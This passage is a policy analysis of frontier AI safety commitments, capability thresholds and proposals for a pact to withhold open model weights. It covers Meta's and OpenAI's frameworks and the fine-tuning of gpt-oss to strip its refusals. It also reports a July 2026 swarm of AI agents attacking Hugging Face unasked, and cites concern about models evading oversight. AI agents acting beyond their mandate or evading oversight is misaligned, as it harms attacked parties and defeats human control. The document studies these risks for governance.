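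Some developers already treat release as part of risk management. Meta's framework makes its mitigations depend partly on its "release plans" and lists staged release among the options, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Of the twelve published frameworks that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, three (Nvidia's, Magic's and Cohere's) have no conditions for halting deployment, although Nvidia's and Magic's do have conditions for halting development. Nvidia publishes open models, but because its framework has no conditions for halting deployment, the meaning of "deploy" hardly matters there.

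A withholding agreement could avoid the whole dispute by naming the publication of weights outright.

### The clauses on unreleased weights

The commitments mention model weights twice, both times describing them as "unreleased". In the opening list of good practices, signatories promise to invest in safeguards against hackers and insiders for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Paragraph III lists security controls for unreleased weights as an example of a risk mitigation.

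Both passages require a company to protect its weights from theft while they are unpublished, and neither limits its freedom to publish them. The word "unreleased" even implies that signatories may release other weights.

However, the duty to prevent theft, combined with the thresholds, makes it harder for developers to justify publishing weights. A company guards its weights because a thief could use the model without its safeguards, and publication gives everyone that ability, including the people who would have stolen the weights. If a company concludes that theft would take the risk over its threshold, it can hardly claim that publication would keep the risk below it. It could reply that publication also helps defenders, who could use the model to find and repair flaws, whereas a thief would not share it with them. That is a fair point, but the company would have to show that publication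 helps defenders more than attackers.

Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include measures to secure model weights. If a framework ties those measures to a capability threshold, that threshold is a reasonable first guess at where the developer should stop publishing weights.

### Assessing a model whose safeguards can be removed

A day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on criteria for assessing the risks of frontier models. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that these may include foreseeable misuse, the setting of deployment, the model's reach, and how well safeguards withstand attack. Publishing a model's weights changes the assessment on each of these criteria.

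*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, gives fine-tuning, input and output filters, and usage monitoring as examples of safeguards against misuse. Only the fine-tuning is built into the weights, and an attacker can undo it, so an honest assessment of an open-weight release counts only the safeguards that would still work against a determined attacker who has the weights.

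The deployment setting is also harder to assess. A company that sells access can see roughly how people use its model, but a developer that publishes the weights has to allow for any use, including uses that depend on tools nobody has built yet. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and new methods of attack can make stronger safeguards necessary even if the model has not changed. A developer therefore has to predict these improvements before publishing the weights and leave a margin for them.

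The risk also lasts longer when weights are published. Under paragraph I, developers commit to assessing risk across a model's whole life, and they cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Monitoring under paragraph V does little to reduce the risk, since the developer cannot update downloaded copies.

### A model just over the line

Suppose a signatory bases its threshold on estimated risk, as the commitments allow, and will not release a model that adds more than a 1% chance per year of a severe cyberattack. Its evaluators estimate that its newest model would add a 1.2% chance without safeguards. The company must choose between selling access to the model and publishing its weights. These figures are illustrative.

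If a developer sells access to a model, it can filter requests, monitor use and ban accounts. Suppose these measures prevent 80% of the risk. If it publishes the weights, the only safeguards left are the refusals trained into the model, which are easy to remove and might deter one attacker in ten.

| Route | Yearly risk that remains | Against the 1% line |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1.2% | Over |
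| Paid access, safeguards prevent 80% | 0.24% | Under |
| Publication, surviving safeguards prevent 10% | 1.08% | Over |
| Publication, surviving safeguards prevent 20% | 0.96% | Under |
| Publication, surviving safeguards prevent 10%, half as many attackers again | 1.62% | Over |

On the broader reading of "deploy", the company may sell access to the model but may not publish its weights. It could publish them later if defenders had by then repaired enough software to halve the risk, since the remaining 0.54% risk would be below the threshold.

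This result, however, is sensitive to the company's estimate of how much risk the surviving safeguards prevent. An estimate of at least a sixth would allow publication, but for a model this close to the threshold, tests could hardly distinguish a tenth from a fifth. Evaluators acting in good faith would therefore approve or refuse publication depending on how cautious they were.

An annual threshold also does not account for how long a model stays available. If the company sells access for two years and then retires the model, the total risk is about 0.5%. The company cannot retire a published model, and at 1.08% a year the risk reaches about 5% over five years. The commitments do not specify the period over which a company should count risk.

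A company determined to publish its model's weights could also adopt the narrow reading of "deploy", or count only the risk that the model adds to what other open-weight models already make possible. It could also raise its threshold, since the commitments let signatories change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The public might never see the assumption behind the decision, because paragraph VII allows the company to withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk if disclosed.

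### Who signed and who published a framework

Sixteen organisations signed the commitments in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.AI). Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

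The safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit. Around that time, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included eleven, though xAI's was only a draft. Nvidia's framework had appeared by the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and a later version of METR's list includes xAI's final text.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published by about the time of the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
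| Draft at the time, final version later | xAI |
| Published soon after the summit | Nvidia |
| Only a partial or narrower document | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| No framework on METR's later list | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The number of published frameworks was still twelve in December 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the problem is not limited to China, since eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no published framework at Z.AI and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Z.AI has since written the open-weight risk framework of November 2026 with Concordia AI, but whether this fulfils its promise depends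 on the company adopting the document as its own policy.

The gaps are largest among the developers a withholding pact would most need. Mistral, Z.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and 01.AI all publish weights, and they are half of the eight signatories without a full framework. They are also smaller than the American leaders, and their size may explain the gaps as much as their openness does. Meta and Nvidia have published frameworks while releasing open models, so a developer can do both.

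### What outside assessors found

Days after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, released the earliest assessment of all sixteen original signatories. It reported that ten had not met every component of the commitments. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something, because the group also judged the content.

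Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. They note that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. An outsider would therefore often be unable to prove that a company had released a model above its own threshold.

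The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice. In the 2026 edition, seven reviewers gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, and Mistral an F. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do.

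Such conditions are hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which makes no exception for what competitors do. A signatory that released an inadequately protected model because a rival had already done so would break that paragraph's promise. But signatories are free to raise their own thresholds, and one that did so before the release could avoid a clear breach.

Mistral objected that the 2026 index penalises open-source efforts, and Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral has a point about some of the grading, since one indicator covers the protection of safeguards from fine-tuning, which is very difficult for a company that publishes weights. But such a company can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral had promised to do two years earlier. Mistral was also one of four companies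 that did not answer the institute's survey.

AI companies that belong to an industry body seem to comply better with voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of American pledges. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The forum publishes technical guidance on such commitments, but its members are large companies that can afford compliance staff, so the study does not show that membership caused the difference.

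### Why the commitments are not a joint agreement

The signatories made their promises to the British and South Korean governments and to the public. Unlike in a joint agreement, no company's duty depends on what another does. If Mistral published a dangerous model, Anthropic would still be bound by its commitments and would have no grounds under them to demand anything from Mistral.

Each company also sets its own thresholds, so if two signatories tested identical models and got identical results, the commitments could allow one to publish its model and forbid the other. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the companies had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ministers in Seoul aimed to develop shared risk thresholds in time for the summit in France, but the companies' commitments did not depend on the ministers succeeding.

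No one is responsible for judging whether a signatory has kept the Seoul commitments, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them. Compliance was already a concern. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, four developers had agreed to let the British government test their models before release, but by April 2024 three had reportedly not given access. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reported that when journalists asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British technology ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

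Some of that regulation now exists. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, developers that sign the AI Act's Code of Practice must submit a framework to the AI Office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the American state bills that became law were the more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does.

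These laws create an enforcer, but each company still writes the rule it must follow. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. A developer that expects fines for breaching its framework also has a reason to keep its promises about open weights vague, or leave them out.

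## Agreeing on a common capability line

The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds. A withholding agreement would need a single threshold that every member accepts, and developers still disagree widely even about biology, where most of them have a threshold.

### Five lines in biology

- **OpenAI** draws its line at the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. In Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers restate it: a model is High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The framework measures "extra" against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests models on laboratory problems and compares their scores with those of biologists with doctorates. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and published weights keep only those that survive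 retraining.
- **Anthropic's** 2025 policy set the line at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its tests included trials that compared people using the model with people using only the internet. Above the line, Anthropic had to protect the weights against theft by most attackers, which is incompatible with publishing them.
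- **Google DeepMind's** framework of February 2025 set the line at a model that could significantly help an actor with few resources to carry out dual-use scientific protocols, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alarm before a model gets there. A model over the line needs tighter security for its weights and a review of its safeguards before release.
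- **Meta** rates a model "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of several threat scenarios, according to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026. Some scenarios involve people of low or moderate skill making known weapons of medium impact, and others involve skilled, well-funded groups making high-impact ones. Meta uses automated tests, expert attempts to provoke harmful answers, and studies with human participants. It may release a high-risk model only after validated mitigations have brought the risk down to moderate or lower.
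- **DeepSeek's** policy, as described earlier, sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with other developers' models. It is the only one of the five whose tiers are written around the decision to publish weights.

Meta's framework lists "open release" as a form of deployment, so for Meta, at least, the dispute over what "deploy" covers is settled.

Two hypothetical models show how much the wording of a capability line matters. Model A can guide someone with a biology degree through making a known agent that could kill thousands, but it does so slightly worse than the best open-weight model. Model B is little use to beginners, but it would save a well-funded private team of specialists months of work on a known high-impact agent. Model B is stronger than any open-weight model and weaker than the best closed ones.

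| Developer's line | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Over | Under |
| Anthropic, 2025 wording | Over | Under, though a separate line for state weapons programmes might apply |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 wording | Over | Under |
| Meta, "high", 2026 | Over | Over |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Lowest tier: may publish after the usual evaluation | Middle tier: needs extra analysis and committee approval |

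DeepSeek could publish Model A, which is over the line for the other four. Only Meta would rate Model B as high-risk, because the other American companies' lines mainly concern how much a model helps people with little skill or money. These conclusions are interpretations of short definitions, and a company's own evaluators might decide differently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also revised their documents since 2025. Even so, if an agreement required each member to withhold models above its own biology line, members would withhold different models.

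### How Meta's line moved

Meta's thresholds are especially relevant because Meta has published more capable models than any other large American company in the group. Meta released its first framework in February 2025 and described it as in line with the Seoul commitments. The framework rated a model "critical" if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and "high" if it would give significant help without uniquely enabling one. It listed "Stop" as the response to a critical model and "Do not release" as the response to a high one.

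In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected to the word "uniquely" because it was unclear whether Meta's model would still meet the threshold if another model could already enable the same attack. The group also pointed out that a model had to have every capability an attack required, so one that solved a single important step might stay under the threshold.

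The April 2026 version replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard, which makes the line easier to cross. It also changed the response to a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the response to a critical one from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version more rigorous. The definition is more rigorous, and the new framework also commits Meta to publishing a report on each frontier release. But crossing the line now has a weaker consequence, which matters most for a pact on weights.

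Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* acknowledged that, before safeguards, the company could not rule out a high rating for the updated model in either chemistry and biology or cybersecurity. On 15 October, Meta released the weights of a related model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The open model builds on version 1.2 and received extra safety training for use outside Meta's own controls, according to a SiliconANGLE report relayed in عرب 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

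If version 1.2 carried the same doubt as version 1.1, the case for publishing it depended heavily on that extra training surviving attempts to remove it. Meta still withholds its strongest model, Muse Wonder. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This policy sets a kind of capability line, but the line is relative to Meta's own best model and rises whenever Meta builds a better one.

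### Testing a model that users will retrain

Before an open release, a developer has to test what the most determined downloader could turn the model into. Meta says that for a model behind an API, its testers consider an attacker who tries clever prompts. For an open release, they also consider one who trains the model further, so they train it on dangerous subjects themselves to estimate the upper limit of what it can do. They also give it tools and supporting software, and they test versions that do not refuse requests.

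Refusals are a weak defence once a model's weights are public. Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while its general abilities stayed largely intact. A refusal score is therefore of little use in evaluating an open release unless somebody measures it after retraining.

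Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran what is probably the clearest public example of such a test, which its researchers called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch. After removing the model's refusals, they trained it further on biology problems, where it could use a web browser, and separately on hacking-competition puzzles, where it could use a command line.

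They then compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and trailed it on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would slightly increase biological risk, and OpenAI released it.

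That conclusion should be treated cautiously for several reasons, most of which the paper concedes. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the researchers didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A real attacker might get further than they did, so "worst case" overstates how severe their test was.

Another limitation has the opposite effect, because the researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models. Retraining would probably have raised their scores, so the gap between gpt-oss and its rivals may be smaller than the results suggest.

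The choice of o3 as a reference point is harder to defend. Showing that a model is about as capable as o3, which is below the line, does not show how far below the line the model is. OpenAI also chose the tests, ran most of them and set the threshold, while wanting to release the model. The researchers did say that they were not making the final decision about risk, and they worked with SecureBio on the external biology tests. But competitors in a pact would be unlikely to accept tests that each company ran on its own models.

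### An absolute line or a marginal one

A shared line could be absolute, like the static baseline described earlier, or marginal, moving with what the public already has.

OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks both use something close to an absolute line. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Meta's framework covers outcomes that existing tools could not produce without general-purpose AI, so a rival's open-weight model does not raise the baseline. When publishing weights, however, both companies have relied on marginal comparisons with existing models. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than earlier OpenAI releases had, because the company could do little once gpt-oss was out.

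Meta did much the same with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model whose weights it published in August 2026. The model card, reposted in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, compares Glimmer's biology scores with those of Kimi K3, a larger open-weight Chinese model. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, Glimmer scored 37% and Kimi K3 48%. Meta thought Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because it was weaker than larger models that anyone could already download. Meta also ran its own tests of the obstacles that attackers face, and rated the risk moderate or lower.

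Under a marginal line, developers don't have to withhold what anyone can already download, but the line rises whenever someone publishes a better model. Suppose, for illustration, that a test scores models from 0 to 100, the absolute line is 70, and the marginal rule lets members publish a model up to 5 points better than the best public one.

| Event | Best public model | Marginal line | Absolute line |
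|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Member 1 publishes a model scoring 64 | 64 | 69 | 70 |
| Member 2 publishes a model scoring 68 | 68 | 73 | 70 |
| Member 3 publishes a model scoring 72 | 72 | 77 | 70 |
| An outsider publishes a model scoring 85 | 85 | 90 | 70 |

All three members followed the marginal rule, and together their releases made a model above the absolute line public. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of real releases could likewise push open-weight models to High or beyond without any single large step. Their own result was 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, about the size of a step in the table.

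The outsider's release then raises the marginal line by 13 points in one day, so members could publish models scoring up to 90, including some more dangerous than the outsider's. Under the absolute line, members would still have to withhold a model scoring 75, and few would do so for long.

A stricter marginal rule, under which members may match the best public model but never exceed it, avoids part of the problem because only outsiders can then raise the limit. DeepSeek's lowest tier comes close to this, since it covers only models weaker than the strongest open-weight one. Its middle tier loses this advantage because it lets the company exceed that level with internal approval.

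Even a matching rule must define carefully what counts as a match. Wallace and colleagues note that two models with the same scores may differ in how easy they are to run or retrain. Muse Glimmer's compressed version takes up less than 20 gigabytes and runs on a good home computer. A small model that scored as well as Kimi K3 would add no new ability as measured by scores, but it would give that ability to many more people.

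Combining an absolute line with a relative one seems workable. The pact could set a fixed line and raise it only if an outsider had published a stronger model. The line could then rise no higher than that model's level, and only in the field where that model was stronger.

### What the ministers promised at Seoul

Governments have already tried to agree on shared thresholds. On 22 May 2024, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The ministers agreed to work towards identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

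The statement gave two examples of severe risk. One was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The first is close to the capability lines that OpenAI and Anthropic later used. But the ministers did not name a test or a score, or say how to weigh their criteria for assessing risk.

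The French summit, held in Paris in February 2025, closed with a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained no risk thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. By then the companies were writing their own thresholds, and Meta had published its first framework a week before the summit. The five lines above differ partly because setting them was left to the companies.

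The ministers' wording would also have left a gap for open-weight models. A risk that is severe only "without appropriate mitigations" may be acceptable in a hosted product but not in a downloadable model. Meta, for example, judged in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) that the remaining catastrophic risk was acceptable for release in Meta AI, its own app. A government threshold for weights would have to apply to the model without a hosted product's safeguards.

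### What a shared line would need

Agreeing to define the threshold as "meaningful help to novices" would not resolve most of the members' disagreement. They would also have to agree on a common test, including the tasks, the tools, the retraining budget and the number of attempts, since each of these can change whether a model crosses the threshold.

Attempts are the simplest case. If a model solves a hacking puzzle with probability *p* each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

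1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With *p* at 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40% after 10 attempts and passes 75% at 28. Meta allows 10 attempts in its cybersecurity tests, and moves a model to harder tests if it reaches 75% in any category of simple challenges. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional-level puzzles. An attacker trying to break into a live system would probably be noticed long before making that many attempts, but one searching published code for flaws on a private machine would not be. The number of attempts to allow in testing therefore depends on which attacker the pact is meant to stop.

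An independent tester would need the weights before release, enough computing power to retrain the model, and no stake in the result. Several organisations already do parts of this. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Muse Spark solved four of six hard or expert-level hacking tasks at least once but could not complete a full attack scenario. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, examined Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models.

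CAISI has the authority and the staff, but a Chinese developer might not give unreleased weights to a U.S. government agency, and an American developer would be very unlikely to give its weights to a Chinese one. A pact across both countries might need a tester in each. The two would follow the same procedure, publish their scores, and share methods but not weights, though members would still have to trust the other country's tester.

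A pact would need a rule for updating the line, because tests become outdated as models improve and new kinds of attack appear. Meta rewrote its own thresholds in April 2026 without needing anyone's consent. In a pact, that freedom would let any member escape its commitment by redefining the line just before a release. It would make sense to let the tester tighten the line quickly but require a vote and a waiting period to loosen it, since members can later fix a line that is too strict but cannot take back a published model.

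An agreement needs a way to settle disputes over noisy test results. Wallace and colleagues report confidence intervals several percentage points wide, so a model might score 68 against a line of 70, with a plausible range of 64 to 72. The developer would say the model is below the line, and its competitors might disagree.

The safer default is to withhold the weights until the dispute is settled, but competitors could then easily delay a rival's product by raising objections. A second test by a different team and a ruling that binds everyone, both within a short deadline of perhaps 30 days, would limit the delay. The people who rule would also have to come from outside the companies. Otherwise, a developer with a model just over the line would need its competitors' permission to sell it.

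## The Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI and the 2026 accords

A shared capability threshold would need an organisation to update it and settle disputes about it. Two non-profits already do related work. The Frontier Model Forum passes sensitive safety information between leading American developers, and the Partnership on AI publishes advice on which models are fit for open release. Neither can punish a company that ignores it. In the second half of 2026 the leading developers began to discuss common limits and signed two accords. The accords mostly concern how fast companies build models and who checks them, and none of their main measures is a rule on publishing weights.

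### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help industry share information with governments, academics and civil society. Under all three, each member decides for itself what to release. The members would also struggle to agree on a common rule for weights, since Anthropic sells only hosted access to its models while Meta and OpenAI have both published the weights of capable ones.

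The Forum's technical documents are more relevant to a pact. Its 2025 report on thresholds, described earlier, distinguished static baselines from marginal risk. In early 2025 the Forum also issued briefs on thresholds for safety frameworks and on reporting tiers for biological safety tests. Another report covers "frontier capability assessments", which test whether a model could, for instance, help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. A withholding pact could borrow its vocabulary and some of its methods from this work, but its signatories would have to agree on a shared threshold, because each Forum member still sets its own.

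The Forum's most concrete joint undertaking is an information-sharing agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data;
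- threats, such as potential attackers, their methods and technical signs of an intrusion;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in weapons development, hacking or acting autonomously.

Sharing information about capabilities of concern could help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose one member retrains its unreleased model and finds that the model can now plan a step in making a pathogen that earlier models always got wrong. If that member tells the others, a member about to publish a similar model knows what to test for. The second member could still publish, because the agreement covers only information sharing.

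The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 *Progress Update* describes the agreement as voluntary and as enabling signatories to share findings. On that description, a member that kept a finding to itself would not break any promise. The full text is not public, however, and a commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

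Companies seem nervous about sharing even warnings. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections so that developers would be able and willing to share information responsibly. It also described informal briefings in which a developer tells a government agency about a new capability or early test results. In testimony for a June hearing, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), made a similar case for trusted channels between industry and policymakers. If companies want legal protection before they exchange test results, they would presumably want much more before they agreed to keep products off the market.

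Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, creates a separate problem for any pact. Even if a developer withholds its weights, an outsider can buy access, collect millions of answers, train a copy that has part of the model's ability, and publish that copy. The Forum's published examples of what members may share do not include distillation. A large harvesting campaign could perhaps count as a threat, and sharing the accounts behind it would help members stop it. But a rival that copies a model to save money is mainly a commercial threat, and the Forum's remit is public safety and national security.

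### The Partnership on AI's advice on open release

The Partnership on AI is older and broader than the Frontier Model Forum. Large technology companies founded it in 2016, and its partners now include universities, media organisations and civil society groups. A company can be a partner without following the Partnership's recommendations.

The Partnership on AI's early work on publication concerned research papers. In 2021 it asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work, research leaders to review those consequences earlier, and conferences to consider them in peer review. In October 2023 it turned to foundation models, which are large general models that others can build products on, and released a draft of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for public comment.

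The Partnership on AI's guidance varies with a model's capability and how its developer plans to release it. In *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a comment to the US government, the Partnership explained that the guidance covers models from narrow and specialised to frontier, and releases from fully closed to fully open. A developer selects its combination on a website and receives a list of recommended practices.

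Boucher, a blogger and critic of the Partnership, selected a frontier model with open access on the website. The website advised providers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" and to consider open availability only once they were confident in their management of the risks. The stated reason was that such models may have unprecedented abilities that nobody has tested enough in use. Boucher called the advice a slap on the wrist that amounted to "don't do that".

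He may be right about the message, but the advice is weaker than a rule. The word "initially" means that it recommends restricted access first and perhaps open release later. The advice Boucher quotes gives no test for when confidence is high enough, so a developer can decide after a month that it is.

In 2024 the Partnership on AI split its advice into three checklists. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), the checklist for open release, covers general-purpose models below the frontier. The other two cover frontier models.

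| | Closed deployment | Restricted release | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Checklist | Checklist | None |
| General-purpose model | None | None | Checklist |

A developer that wants to publish the weights of a frontier model therefore has no checklist to follow. The Partnership may have left the box empty because it thinks nobody should release such weights yet, which would fit the 2023 advice. But a developer could equally conclude that the question is open. A withholding agreement would need an explicit rule for this case.

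The Partnership's definition of a frontier model also shifts as models improve. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes frontier models as paradigm-shifting general-purpose models that advance the current state of the art. As under the Seoul definition, a model therefore leaves the category once newer ones overtake it, even if those are closed, and the advice against open release no longer applies to it. The Partnership's threshold can rise even when nobody has published stronger weights, unlike DeepSeek's lowest tier, which rises when somebody does.

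Public commenters on the 2023 draft argued that as models spread, responsibility for safety extends beyond the developer. In response, the Partnership's 2024 checklist emphasises the "value chain" of an open model, meaning everyone involved in supplying, adapting and using it. *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI's list of this work, includes a July 2024 piece on mitigating risks along that chain.

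Sharing responsibility makes sense for a mostly harmless model, because a hospital or software company that adapts it can test it for its own purposes. It helps much less with a model above a dangerous capability threshold, because the concern there is users who do not want to act responsibly.

There is little evidence that developers follow the guidance. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it, but this shows only that the guidance is available. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in 2026, described earlier, nearly matched the order the Partnership had recommended three years before: vetted partners, then wider access, then weights. However, Z.AI could easily have arrived at that order independently.

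### From an employees' letter to talks among rivals

In 2026, the employees were the first to call for common limits. Their petition for an international framework, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July. Amodei adopted the phrase on 12 September.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build its own successors, which could outrun developers' ability to understand and control it. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

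- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, and he has asked for an antitrust waiver.
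- Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of the steps concerns publishing weights, but embedded evaluators would be useful to a withholding pact. Competitors are unlikely to trust tests that a developer runs on its own model, as discussed in the previous section. An evaluator inside the company would see the results before release and could report a model that had exceeded the capability threshold. Amodei calls this step the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and notes that banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

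Amodei also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models show plenty of what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument applies only partly to withholding weights. Slowing development gives developers time to study their models, whereas withholding weights mainly gives time to the people who would have to defend against them, such as software companies and public health agencies. These defenders gain little unless the developer also gives them access or tells them what to prepare for.

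On the same day, Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure in San Francisco, proposed nearly the reverse of withholding in *An open letter to Dario*. He wanted a law requiring any company that offers a model to the public to publish that model's weights, with internal and research models exempt. He argued that this would slow the race, though it would hurt Anthropic, which would have to publish Claude Fable's weights on the day of release.

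The law would probably slow investment, because companies would struggle to recover the cost of a model that any rival could host. But it would also strip the removable safeguards from every frontier model on sale. Companies would have a strong incentive to keep their best models for internal use, which is where Amodei thinks the danger of self-improvement lies. Gold's proposal shows that someone can want a slower race and still oppose withholding.

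The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies had discussed creating an industry standards body before Amodei's essay appeared. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a Washington briefing days after the essay that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. The talks have since drawn an antitrust lawsuit.

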